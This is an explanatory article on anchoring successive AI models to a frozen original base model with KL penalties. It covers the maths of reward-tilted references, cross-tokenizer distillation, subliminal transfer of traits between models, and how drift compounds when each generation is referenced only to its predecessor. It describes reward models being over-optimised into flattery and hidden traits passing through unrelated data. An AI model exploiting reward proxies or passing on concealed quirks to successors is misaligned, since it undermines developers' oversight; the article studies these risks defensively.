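# Anchoring successive AI models to an original human-trained base model

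## Base models, reference models and the KL penalty

Anchoring successive AI models to an original base model is a proposed safeguard for when AI systems help build their own successors. A developer would keep one early language model, trained mostly on text that people wrote, and never change it. Training would penalize every later model for behaving differently from the early one, and the penalty would grow with the difference. The fixed comparison is meant to keep small departures from human text and judgment from accumulating over generations. No published work seems to have tested the whole scheme on real generations of large models, but researchers have studied the penalty itself for nearly a decade, using it to limit how much a model's behavior changes during a single training run.

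The proposal becomes more pressing as AI does more of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported the September 2026 figures: Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale, which Anthropic took from the research institute Epoch AI, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the areas Anthropic measured. The 26% figure deserves some caution because Claude agents made the ratings. According to Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*, one agent picked out about 15,000 pieces of work from internal messages and documents, another examined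 how each was done, and a third scored the AI's share on a six-level scale.

In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which puts Claude's share of code contributions above 90% in September 2026 and includes the phrase "each version of Claude is used to help build the next". The filing also lists generating training data and automating safety audits among Claude's jobs. Training data and audits are much more direct routes than code for one model's habits to reach the next.

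In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it called that share uncertain. It also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the end of November that AI still could not make its own successor, though it "may be capable of it in the near future". Tech Trenches' *Same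 Song, New Ticker*, which is sceptical of the company's motives, quotes this line.

People still direct the work of building AI models, so the question of what passes from one model to the next is partly about the near future. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that the methods people use to shape AI behaviour would matter much more if systems could fully build their successors. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, it also warned that the occasional misalignment seen in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand once such models are building their successors. An anchor is one answer to that worry, though how much drift accumulates over a chain of models depends on whether the reference model ever changes.

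### Pretraining and post-training

A language model starts as a network with random numerical weights. In pretraining, a developer runs it on a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text roughly as its training text tends to continue. If the prompt is a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Mathematically, a model is a probability distribution over all possible outputs for each prompt.

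Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of example conversations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, another process gives each one a score, called the reward, and training raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. Nobody can write down what people want from an assistant as a formula, so developers use a proxy reward, which only approximates it. Often the proxy is a second network, the reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. For mathematics and code, it may be a program that checks the result.

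A reward model is reliable only on outputs somewhat like those it was trained on. If the language model is trained too hard against it, the language model produces outputs that score very well but that people dislike. The KL penalty exists mainly to prevent this. A third kind of post-training, preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the penalty built in.

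### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

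Suppose a user shows a chatbot a mediocre poem and asks for an opinion, and only two answers are possible, a frank one and a flattering one. The reference model gives the frank answer 90% of the time and the flattering one 10%. After some post-training, the new model gives each half the time. Averaged over the new model's answers, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. Averaged over the reference model's answers, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. Because the value depends on which model's answers are averaged over, KL is not a true distance, though practitioners often speak of "KL distance".

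The reverse KL, here 0.51, averages over the trained model's own outputs, and the forward KL averages over the reference's outputs or a fixed set of data. The gap between them widens at the extremes. If a new model always gives the frank answer and never the flattering one, its reverse KL is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats. Its forward KL is infinite, because the reference sometimes gives an answer to which the new model assigns probability zero. A reverse KL penalty therefore penalizes a model heavily for doing what the reference would rarely do and lightly for ceasing to do some of what the reference did. The choice matters for an anchor because the reverse form mostly guards against new behaviour, while the forward form also guards against the loss of old behaviour.

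The KL divergence between two language models has to be estimated, because nobody can sum over all their possible outputs. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert estimates the reverse form by sampling an output from the model in training, computing the log-probability of each token under both that model and the frozen reference, and adding up the differences. Long outputs can therefore have large totals. An average difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer.

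Both directions of KL appear in ordinary training. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL from the example data to the model, apart from a constant that training cannot affect. RL samples from the model itself and, with the penalty included, minimises a reverse KL. Lambert cites results in which RL preserved earlier abilities better, even though forward KL pushes a model to cover everything in its target. Chu and colleagues (2025) took a model that navigated by visual scenes, post-trained it on directions such as north and east, and then tested it on left and right. Accuracy under the changed rule rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL but fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning. The target of supervised fine-tuning is the new set of examples, and its loss contains no term for the earlier model, so it does not penalise forgetting the old ability.

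That result shows that the distribution a model is compared with matters at least as much as the direction of the KL. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), also in Lambert's account, found that forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked the KL between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's data (R² = 0.96). Both findings concern one model and one round of post-training, so they do not show what happens over several generations.

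### The penalised objective and its solution

The standard way to use the penalty is to subtract it from the reward. Training then seeks the model that maximises

average reward − β · D(model ‖ reference)

where β is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. This objective has an exact solution. For each output y to a given prompt, the best model's probability is

best(y) = reference(y) · exp( reward(y) / β ) / Z

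with Z the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Start from the reference, multiply each output's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and renormalise. Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". The proof is short. Write out the reverse KL from any model to this tilted distribution, and it comes to the ordinary KL from the reference, minus the average reward divided by β, plus ln Z. The last term does not depend on the model. What remains is the objective divided by −β, so making the objective as large as possible is the same as making the model match the tilted reference.

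Return to the poem, and let the proxy reward be 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the frank one, as might happen if the people who rated answers liked praise. With β at 0.5 the flattering answer's probability of 0.1 gets multiplied by e², about 7.39, and becomes 0.739. The frank answer's 0.9 stays as it was. Dividing both by their sum gives 45% flattering and 55% frank. Such a model earns an average reward of 0.45, pays about 0.20 in penalty and nets 0.25. A model that always flattered would earn the full 1 but pay 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, and end up below zero. A copy of the reference would earn 0.1 and pay nothing. Other values of β give very different mixtures:

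| β | Flattering answers | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |

Two features of the solution matter for an anchor. First, the penalty resists movement towards whatever the reward favours, good or bad, so a reward for correct arithmetic would meet the same resistance as a reward for flattery. Second, an output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, because the tilt only multiplies the reference probabilities. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability to an output, but if the reference model makes an output extremely unlikely, the trained model will produce it regularly only if its reward is correspondingly large or β is small.

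DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to infer rewards from the model's probabilities. If the best model is a tilted reference, then the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference's, plus a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the gap between their rewards is β times the difference between their log-ratios. In the example with β at 0.5, the log-ratio is ln(0.451/0.1), or 1.51, for flattery and ln(0.549/0.9), or −0.49, for frankness. The difference is 2, and multiplying it by β gives the original reward gap of 1. DPO assumes that with a gap of 1, a person prefers the better-rewarded answer about 73% of the time, and it adjusts the model until these implied preferences fit the recorded ones. The developer needs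 no reward model or RL loop, but still needs the reference's probabilities for every answer in the data.

### The penalty's early history

The technique is older than large language models. Jaques and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained networks on melodies and molecules, then used RL to improve their outputs, with a KL penalty to keep each network close to the original. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, with rewards learned from human comparisons of short passages.

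Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL and adjusted β during training, raising it to pull the model back when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. According to the formula Lambert reproduces, each adjustment changed β by at most 2%. Runs from different random starting points therefore ended at about the same KL, which made them comparable. Later work returned to a small constant β, and many recipes for recent reasoning models have no KL penalty.

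Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to models that summarise Reddit posts. As they loosened it and let the model move further from the reference, the reward model's predicted score kept rising, but human readers liked the summaries less. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used the penalty in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into the RL stage, because the model had got worse at standard language benchmarks. Of the methods in this early work, this mixing comes closest to anchoring a model on human writing, because it pulls the model towards the pretraining text itself.

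However, the reference model was sometimes already fine-tuned. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2 itself or a lightly fine-tuned version. Stiennon and Ouyang each used a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty covered only the distance that RL added. A KL penalty measured from a base model would also cover everything supervised fine-tuning had changed, including much of what makes the model an assistant.

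The larger difference is how long the reference model is used. In all of this work, developers froze a model at the start of RL and compared the model in training against it until the run finished. The next model got a new reference from its own pretraining, and no term in its objective linked the new reference to the old one. Under the proposal, each successor would train against the same original weights, however many years after their pretraining.

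## How a new model could be tied to an old one

Comparing a model with a frozen copy of itself is easy because the two share a vocabulary, an architecture and starting weights. A successor several generations later may share none of these with the anchor. It may split text into different tokens, have more layers, read much longer inputs, take images, or mostly call software tools that did not exist when the anchor's pretraining ended. Developers could tie such a model to the anchor's outputs, to the human text behind the anchor, or to the anchor's weights.

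### A KL penalty on every token

The most direct method applies the usual KL penalty to the new model. The new model writes an output, the anchor scores each token, and the penalty is subtracted from the reward, as in an ordinary RL run. In Lambert's code, the only extra work is one forward pass (a single run of the network, with no learning) through the frozen anchor.

This form needs both models to share a vocabulary. A model's output at each position is a list of probabilities, one for every token it knows, and the KL formula compares two such lists entry by entry. Entry 4,000 therefore has to stand for the same piece of text in both lists, which is rarely the case between model families. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokeniser of the open model Bloomz contains only 30% of the vocabulary of Mistral, another open model.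 The positions don't line up either. For example, Llama 3 models write "201" as a single token, while Qwen3 models use three, one for each digit.

The successor can have a different architecture, because the penalty uses only output probabilities. A longer context is harder to handle. If the successor can take in a million tokens and the anchor only eight thousand, the anchor has to score each stretch of output without most of the earlier text. When the successor correctly recalls a name from the start of a long document, the anchor will give that name a low probability, and the penalty will discourage the very ability that the longer context provides. A text-only anchor gives no probabilities for images or sound, so the penalty can cover only the text.

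An anchor can score tool calls, since they are usually structured text that makes a program run, but unfamiliar formatting can dominate the score. Suppose a call contains ten tokens of such formatting, and the successor gives each a probability close to 1 while the anchor gives each a probability of one in a thousand. The formatting alone adds 10 × ln 1000, or about 69 nats. In the earlier poem example, a model that had become flattering half the time was only 0.51 nats from its reference. Unless developers exempt the formatting or apply the penalty only to chosen prompts, the formatting will outweigh any change in disposition. The anchor may adapt to the format after a few calls in the same context, which would lower the penalty for later ones.

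Developers of tool-using models have been dropping the penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement in RL, Lambert reports, and the published recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference model. His own group tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set its weight, β, to zero. In runs of 20 or more turns, the failures came mainly from mismatches between the model in training and the version generating its samples, rather than from distance to the starting model. Anchoring an agent would thus add a constraint and do little to help the training run itself.

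### Scoring the whole output as text

A developer can avoid the vocabulary problem by comparing texts instead of tokens. The successor writes an output, the code converts it to plain text, the anchor's tokeniser splits that text in its own way, and the anchor's log-probabilities for the pieces add up to a single score. Both models assign probabilities to strings of characters, so a KL divergence between them exists even if they share no tokens. The penalty then has two parts:

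−β · D(successor ‖ anchor) = β · average ln anchor(y) + β · entropy of the successor

Entropy here measures how varied the successor's outputs are. Without the entropy term, training would push the successor towards the anchor's single most likely answer to every prompt. In the poem example, the anchor gave the frank answer 90% of the time. The full penalty is smallest for a successor that is also frank 90% of the time, but the anchor's average score alone is highest for one that is always frank.

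The score is slightly biased because the two models condition on slightly different information. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) illustrates this with the tokens "Hello" and "Worl". The tokeniser would have used a single token for "World", so the fragment "Worl" reveals that the next letter is not "d". A different tokeniser would reveal different things about the text that follows. The correction is to multiply a passage's probability by the probability that the next token begins with a space or another boundary character. A larger drawback is that the successor receives one number for a long output, and RL has to infer which tokens contributed to it. Scoring separate chunks, cut wherever both tokenisers have a boundary, recovers some of that detail.

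### Distillation from the anchor

In distillation, the anchor is the teacher and the new model is the student. Lambert's *Lecture 7* describes three procedures. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes outputs and the student trains on them as ordinary text. In per-token distillation, both models read an existing text and the student learns to match the teacher's full list of probabilities at every position. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities.

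On-policy distillation minimises the same reverse KL as the token-by-token penalty. An anchor penalty is therefore on-policy distillation with a reward added, and a developer could move between the two by changing β. A student trained only on its teacher's text has had no training on what follows its own mistakes. In an analysis borrowed from imitation learning, such a student's total error grows, in the worst case, with the square of the output's length, and training on its own outputs reduces this growth to linear. Lambert treats the result as an analogy for language models.

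Distilling from written samples works for any tokeniser or architecture, but it discards the probabilities of everything else the teacher might have written. *TokAlign* (2025) replaced models' vocabularies so that teacher and student matched, then trained students on 235 million tokens. Token-level distillation did significantly better than training on the teacher's text alone. Samples are also limited to what the anchor can do. An old base model will write plausible essays and forum posts, but not competent transcripts of an agent at work.

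### Human text in place of a reference model

Mixing pretraining text into RL, as in InstructGPT, pulls a model directly towards human writing. Each update uses one batch of prompts for RL and one batch of documents from the pretraining corpus. The RL objective includes an extra term, equal to a constant γ times the average log-probability that the model gives those documents. Maximising this term minimises a forward KL from the corpus to the model, so the corpus itself is the reference.

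The method uses no frozen network, so it still works after most changes of design. Developers can split old text with a new tokeniser, feed it to any architecture and join documents to fill a longer context. For a model that handles images, they can add photographs and drawings that people made. Tool calls are harder to cover, since people left few records of working in that format. The main weakness is that the term acts while the model is continuing documents, whereas the penalty on outputs acts on the chat itself. A network can predict a 2015 newspaper article very well and still flatter the user in a chat, because it can tell the two apart by the layout of the input.

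### The original weights

An anchor on weights comes in two versions. A developer can restart every generation from the original weights and post-train afresh, so that nothing passes from one generation to the next through the weights, though habits can still pass through training data and reward models. Or the developer can train as usual and add a penalty

λ · Σ (w − w₀)²

where w runs over the model's weights, w₀ is the original value of each one, and λ sets the strength. The penalty needs no anchor outputs and no forward pass through the anchor. Its sum, however, pairs each weight with one particular original weight. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two open models from the same family, differ in their number of layers and in their width, so they cannot share initial weights, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, point out. For the same reason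 most of the larger model's weights have no partner to stay close to.

Weight anchors don't work when the successor has its own pretraining run, even if both models have the same architecture. Reordering the hidden units inside a layer can move a network's weights a long way without changing its behaviour, so two networks that behave alike can be far apart in weight space. A small change in weights can also alter behaviour considerably. Weight anchors therefore suit a line of models that all grow out of one network. Models in such a line can still change tokeniser, because a new tokeniser replaces only the layers that read and write tokens.

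| Form | New tokeniser | New architecture | Longer context | Images or sound | Unfamiliar tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty per token | Fails without alignment | Works | Up to the anchor's limit | Text only | Mostly measures formatting |
| Score of whole text | Works, slightly biased | Works | Up to the anchor's limit | Text only | Mostly measures formatting |
| Distillation from samples | Works | Works | Short samples only | Text only | No competent samples |
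| Pretraining text | Works | Works | Works | Works with human-made media | Little human data |
| Original weights | New input and output layers go free | Fails | Usually works | Added parts go free | Works, but says little about behaviour |

### Matching models that split text differently

Mismatched tokenisers have received the most research, because developers want small models to learn from strong teachers in other families. Boizard and colleagues proposed universal logit distillation (ULD) in 2024. At each position, ULD sorts the teacher's probabilities and the student's from largest to smallest, then adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. This loss ignores which token each probability belongs to, so the student has to learn that from ordinary next-token training.

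This is a serious defect for anchoring. Suppose the two answers about the poem were single tokens, and the anchor gave 90% to the frank answer and 10% to the flattering one. A successor with the percentages reversed would have the same sorted list of probabilities, so its ULD distance from the anchor would be zero.

Later methods preserve more information about which token is which. GOLD, which Patiño and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares tokens directly when both vocabularies contain the same string and sorts only the rest. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) showed that sorting can handle the remaining tokens badly. Llama has 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers, none of which are in Qwen's vocabulary. A small Llama model that learned from a Qwen teacher through GOLD scored 2.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the same model with extra training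 and no teacher scored 10.3%. With the X-Token method, which links "201" to the digits 2, 0 and 1 and puts most of the weight on the first, the model scored 15.5%.

Approximate likelihood matching (ALM), from Minixhofer and colleagues, finds chunks of text where both tokenisers have boundaries and compares the probability each model gives to the whole chunk. Everything else the models might have written goes into one remaining category. Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, add alternatives to that comparison. Where one model has a token for "120" and the other spells it out, their method also compares the probabilities of 121, 122 and so on up to 129, and puts what is left in a residual category. They trained the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with each method and averaged its accuracy on five benchmarks:

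| Method | Qwen3-4B as teacher | Phi-4-mini as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ULD | 29.2% | 32.5% |
| GOLD | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| ALM | 31.9% | 32.5% |
| X-Token | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| CSD | 33.8% | 35.8% |

The same training without a teacher gave 30.8%, and a teacher from Llama's own family gave 31.0%. With the Qwen teacher, ULD did worse than training without a teacher. CSD with two larger teachers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model average scores of 56.7% and 59.0% across four benchmarks, compared with 54.6% without a teacher.

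These scores measure how much a weak student gains from a strong teacher, but an anchor would usually be the weaker model, used to restrain its successor. The loss should therefore reach its minimum only when the two models' predictions agree, which Minixhofer and colleagues require of what they call pure distillation. By their account, earlier methods lacked this property and could only supplement ordinary training. A penalty in RL must also work on the successor's own outputs. Several 2026 methods do this across tokenisers, though Yang and colleagues tested theirs only on fixed text and expect it to work on a model's own outputs too. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh et al., 2026) instead compares models on bytes, which all tokenisers share. No student in these tests had more than about 8 billion parameters.

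Developers could also convert the anchor to the new model's tokeniser once, instead of aligning every sample. Minixhofer and colleagues moved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to Qwen's vocabulary by distilling it into a copy of itself. Its average over seven benchmarks fell only from 59.3% to 58.6%, but its score on Chinese exam questions fell from 40.2% to 33.3%. Conversion to plain bytes lowered the average by roughly six to seven points. Conversion changes the model slightly, so a developer who changes tokenisers several times should convert from the original weights each time, or the anchor will drift too.

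### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on a teacher model's traits through text that appears unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, a teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers. A student model trains on these numbers, which contain no references to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer "cat". Cloud's group found this reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

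Their explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher's weights are these initial weights plus a small change δ. On any input, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that relates small changes in weights to changes in outputs. A student at the initial weights that takes one step to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's moves in the direction JᵀJδ. The component of this step along δ is proportional to |Jδ|², which is never negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher and normally leads towards it, whatever the data were about. Some parts of δ may still not transfer to the student. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) cautions that this guarantee covers only the first step near the shared start, not a long training run.

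Cloud and colleagues found little transfer through numbers when teacher and student had different base models, but later results weaken that finding. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student answered "cat" 57% to 80% of the time. The Llama student did so a few percent of the time, up from none in 1,000 answers. Each setting was run only once.

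Tang and colleagues tested the question more systematically on small open models. They counted how many students ended up giving the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When the two models had the same initial weights but shuffled pretraining data, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came only after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. The teacher and student therefore do not need to share a starting model, but sharing one makes the effect far stronger when the student sees only sampled numbers.

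Preferences pass between different models more reliably when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. When Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and match the teacher's probabilities, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage in the main comparison. The smallest model, Pythia-160M, passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters. An old anchor would also have to teach larger models. But much of this transfer was hardly subliminal. In a related test with a 160-million-parameter teacher and a 410-million-parameter student, almost nothing passed once the researchers removed animal names from the loss.

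It is unclear how far any of this applies to training large models. Blank and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), saw no transfer in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M.

If the pattern holds, a successor with a new network that gets only samples from the anchor will learn what the samples show but few of the anchor's other tendencies. Meanwhile, if the developer's current model writes training data for a sibling built on the same base, the current model's quirks will transfer more strongly. A developer who wants the anchor to counter those quirks should train on the anchor's probabilities. The anchor's own faults will also transfer this way, and filtering its text will not reliably remove them.

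### The running cost

The extra compute needed to score every training sample depends on the anchor's size. Suppose one forward pass of the successor takes 1 unit of compute per token. Learning from the token then takes about 3 units, because the backward pass that computes the updates takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. In RL, writing the token takes about 1 more. If the anchor is a fraction r of the successor's size, scoring adds r units, which is about r/4 of the original total in RL and r/3 in supervised training. An anchor as large as the successor would add about 25% to the compute of an RL run, one a tenth of the size 2.5%, and one a hundredth of the size 0.25%. The true share in RL is probably lower, because models write one token at a time but can score a finished text in a single, more efficient pass. If the anchor stays the same size as successors grow, its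 share of the compute falls. The anchor also takes up memory.

Aligning two tokenisers can take longer than running the anchor. Sreenivas and colleagues timed a training step at 0.59 seconds with a shared tokeniser, 0.75 with X-Token, 1.17 with ALM and 5.25 with CDM, the slowest method they tried. Some of this time can be saved. Yang and colleagues cut their step from 7.45 seconds to 3.66 by keeping only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position, and lost a quarter of a point in average accuracy. Their teacher was about four times the size of the student, so a small anchor should add relatively less time when the successor is large. The developer can run the anchor once and store its probabilities for distillation on a fixed set of texts, but a penalty on the successor's own outputs needs fresh scores throughout training.

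## A fixed reference versus one that is replaced each generation

In training code, a penalty for departing from the original model differs from a penalty for departing from the previous model only in the reference weights, but over several generations the results are very different. If a developer penalises the second model for departing from the first, the third for departing from the second, and so on, the models can eventually end up any distance from the original, however small each permitted step is.

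### How the rewards add up

Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best model is the reward-tilted reference described earlier. Let p₀ be the original model and r₁ the reward in the first generation. The first successor is

p₁(y) = p₀(y) · exp( r₁(y)/β ) / Z₁

The second generation takes p₁ as its reference and trains on a reward r₂. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

p₂(y) = p₁(y) · exp( r₂(y)/β ) / Z₂ = p₀(y) · exp( (r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β ) / (Z₁Z₂)

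Every later generation adds its own reward to the exponent. After T generations,

p_T(y) = p₀(y) · exp( (r₁(y) + … + r_T(y))/β ) / Z

The intermediate references cancel out, leaving only the original model and the sum of all the rewards. If the reward is the same in every generation, the sum is T times that reward, so T generations at weight β produce exactly the model that a single run against the original would produce at weight β/T.

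In the earlier poem example, a weight of 5 limited the rise in the probability of the flattering answer to 2 percentage points, from 10% to 12%. If each new model becomes the next reference and the weight stays at 5, that probability reaches 23% after five generations, 45% after ten and 94% after twenty-five. Each generation moves at most about 0.005 nats from its predecessor, and the twenty-five steps sum to less than 0.1 nats, but the last model is 1.96 nats from the first. If every generation is trained against the original instead, the probability stays at 12% in all twenty-five.

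Because only the sum matters, opposing rewards cancel. One reward model might slightly favour long answers and the next slightly favour short ones, with little lasting effect. But a bias that every reward model shares, such as slightly favouring praise, adds up over the generations.

The same arithmetic applies even if the training objective includes no reference model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a model produces K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. They assume people pick an output with probability proportional to exp(reward). As K grows large, each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(reward) and renormalises, so t rounds equal one KL-penalised run from the first model with β = 1/t. They also prove that the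 chain converges to the highest-reward outputs the first model could produce, and that the variance in reward falls to zero. Developers who train each model on the best outputs of the last one are therefore weakening an implicit KL penalty every generation, whether or not they use RL.

### Two different problems

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) states this distinction most directly. In each round of training, the model generates pairs of solutions to mathematical problems, a preference signal marks the better one, and a variant of DPO updates the model. The algorithm allows either kind of reference. If the reference stays at the initial model, every round searches the same region around that model, and the process maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from it. If each round's model becomes the next reference,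 the penalty limits only how far the model moves in each round, so the process maximises the reward alone, in small steps.

Optimisation researchers call the second procedure mirror descent. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026), which presents a method for control problems, gives a closed form for each step. The result is the same tilted reference, with the previous model in place of the original.

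The weight β therefore determines where training ends up when the reference is fixed, but only how fast training reaches its endpoint when the reference moves. With a moving reference, doubling β doubles the number of generations needed for the same drift. Xiong and colleagues deliberately accept this because a moving reference did better on tests resembling the training problems, though they expect a strong fixed penalty to help on other tasks. Their rounds all belong to one training project, so the result is not direct evidence about successive generations of models, but the algebra is the same.

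### A worked example with numbers on a line

The growth is easier to follow with a simpler distribution than text. Suppose a model's output is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, and the original model has mean 0. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means. If the reward is proportional to x, with slope a, tilting the distribution by exp(ax/β) moves its mean by a/β and leaves its variance unchanged. With a = 0.2 and β = 1, one generation shifts the mean by 0.2, which gives a KL divergence of 0.2²/2, or 0.02 nats.

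If every generation uses its predecessor as the reference, each diverges from that reference by the same 0.02 nats. After ten generations the mean has moved by 2, so the divergence from the original is 2²/2, or 2 nats. That is 100 times the divergence of one step, and ten times the sum of the ten steps' divergences. When all the steps go the same way, divergence from the original grows with the square of the number of generations. If the steps went in random directions, the expected divergence after ten generations would be 0.2 nats.

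A shift of 2 is a large change in behaviour. The original model produces a number above 2 about 2.3% of the time, the first successor 3.6% of the time, and the tenth half the time. But an auditor who compared each model only with the one before it would never see the frequency of any kind of output change by more than about eight percentage points.

### Splitting the penalty

A developer may want to limit both the change from one model to the next, which keeps training stable, and the total change since the beginning. The objective can include two penalties:

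average reward − λ · D(model ‖ original) − μ · D(model ‖ predecessor)

The best model is then a weighted geometric average of the original and the predecessor, tilted by the reward:

p_t(y) = p₀(y)^(λ/(λ+μ)) · p_(t−1)(y)^(μ/(λ+μ)) · exp( r(y)/(λ+μ) ) / Z

In the example with numbers, the objective is a·m − λm²/2 − μ(m − m_(t−1))²/2. Setting its derivative to zero gives

m_t = (a + μ · m_(t−1)) / (λ + μ)

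At the limit the mean stops changing, so m = a/λ. The limit therefore depends on λ, the weight on the original, but not on μ, the weight on the predecessor, which only slows the approach. With a = 0.2, λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.9, the first step is again 0.2, but the mean reaches only about 1.3 after ten generations and never passes 2. The table compares this with a penalty on the predecessor alone and a penalty on the original alone, each with weight 1. Each cell gives the shift in the mean, then the divergence from the original.

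| Generation | Predecessor only | Split, 0.1 and 0.9 | Original only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (0.02 nats) | 0.2 (0.02 nats) | 0.2 (0.02 nats) |
| 5 | 1.0 (0.5 nats) | 0.82 (0.34 nats) | 0.2 (0.02 nats) |
| 10 | 2.0 (2 nats) | 1.30 (0.85 nats) | 0.2 (0.02 nats) |
| 20 | 4.0 (8 nats) | 1.76 (1.54 nats) | 0.2 (0.02 nats) |
| 50 | 10.0 (50 nats) | 1.99 (1.98 nats) | 0.2 (0.02 nats) |

The first step is the same in all three columns, so a test on a single generation would not distinguish the schemes. With the split penalty, drift always stops eventually, but it may stop too far from the original. With a tenth of the weight on the original, the chain eventually moves as far as the unanchored chain does in ten generations. To limit total drift to 0.5, the developer would need λ = 0.4.

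Magnetic mirror descent, a method used in game-playing AI, already combines both kinds of reference. Its update, as *NashDreamer* (2026) describes it, subtracts one KL penalty towards a fixed "magnet" and another towards the previous version of the player. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the magnet is meant to prevent oscillation, and removing its term leaves ordinary mirror descent. The overview also cites a proof that the method converges exponentially fast in simple games when the magnet is uniform, meaning that it favours no move over another. However, the magnet also makes the player settle into an equilibrium in which it still makes inferior moves some of the time, so a perfect opponent could always gain something against it.

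*NashDreamer* adds that its developers know of no convergence proof for the case where the magnet changes. Suppose the developer in the numerical example keeps the split above but replaces the original with the current model every ten generations. The mean then moves by 1.3 every ten generations, reaching 6.5 after fifty, and has no limit. Some developers also reset the reference within a single run, which has a similar effect on a smaller scale.

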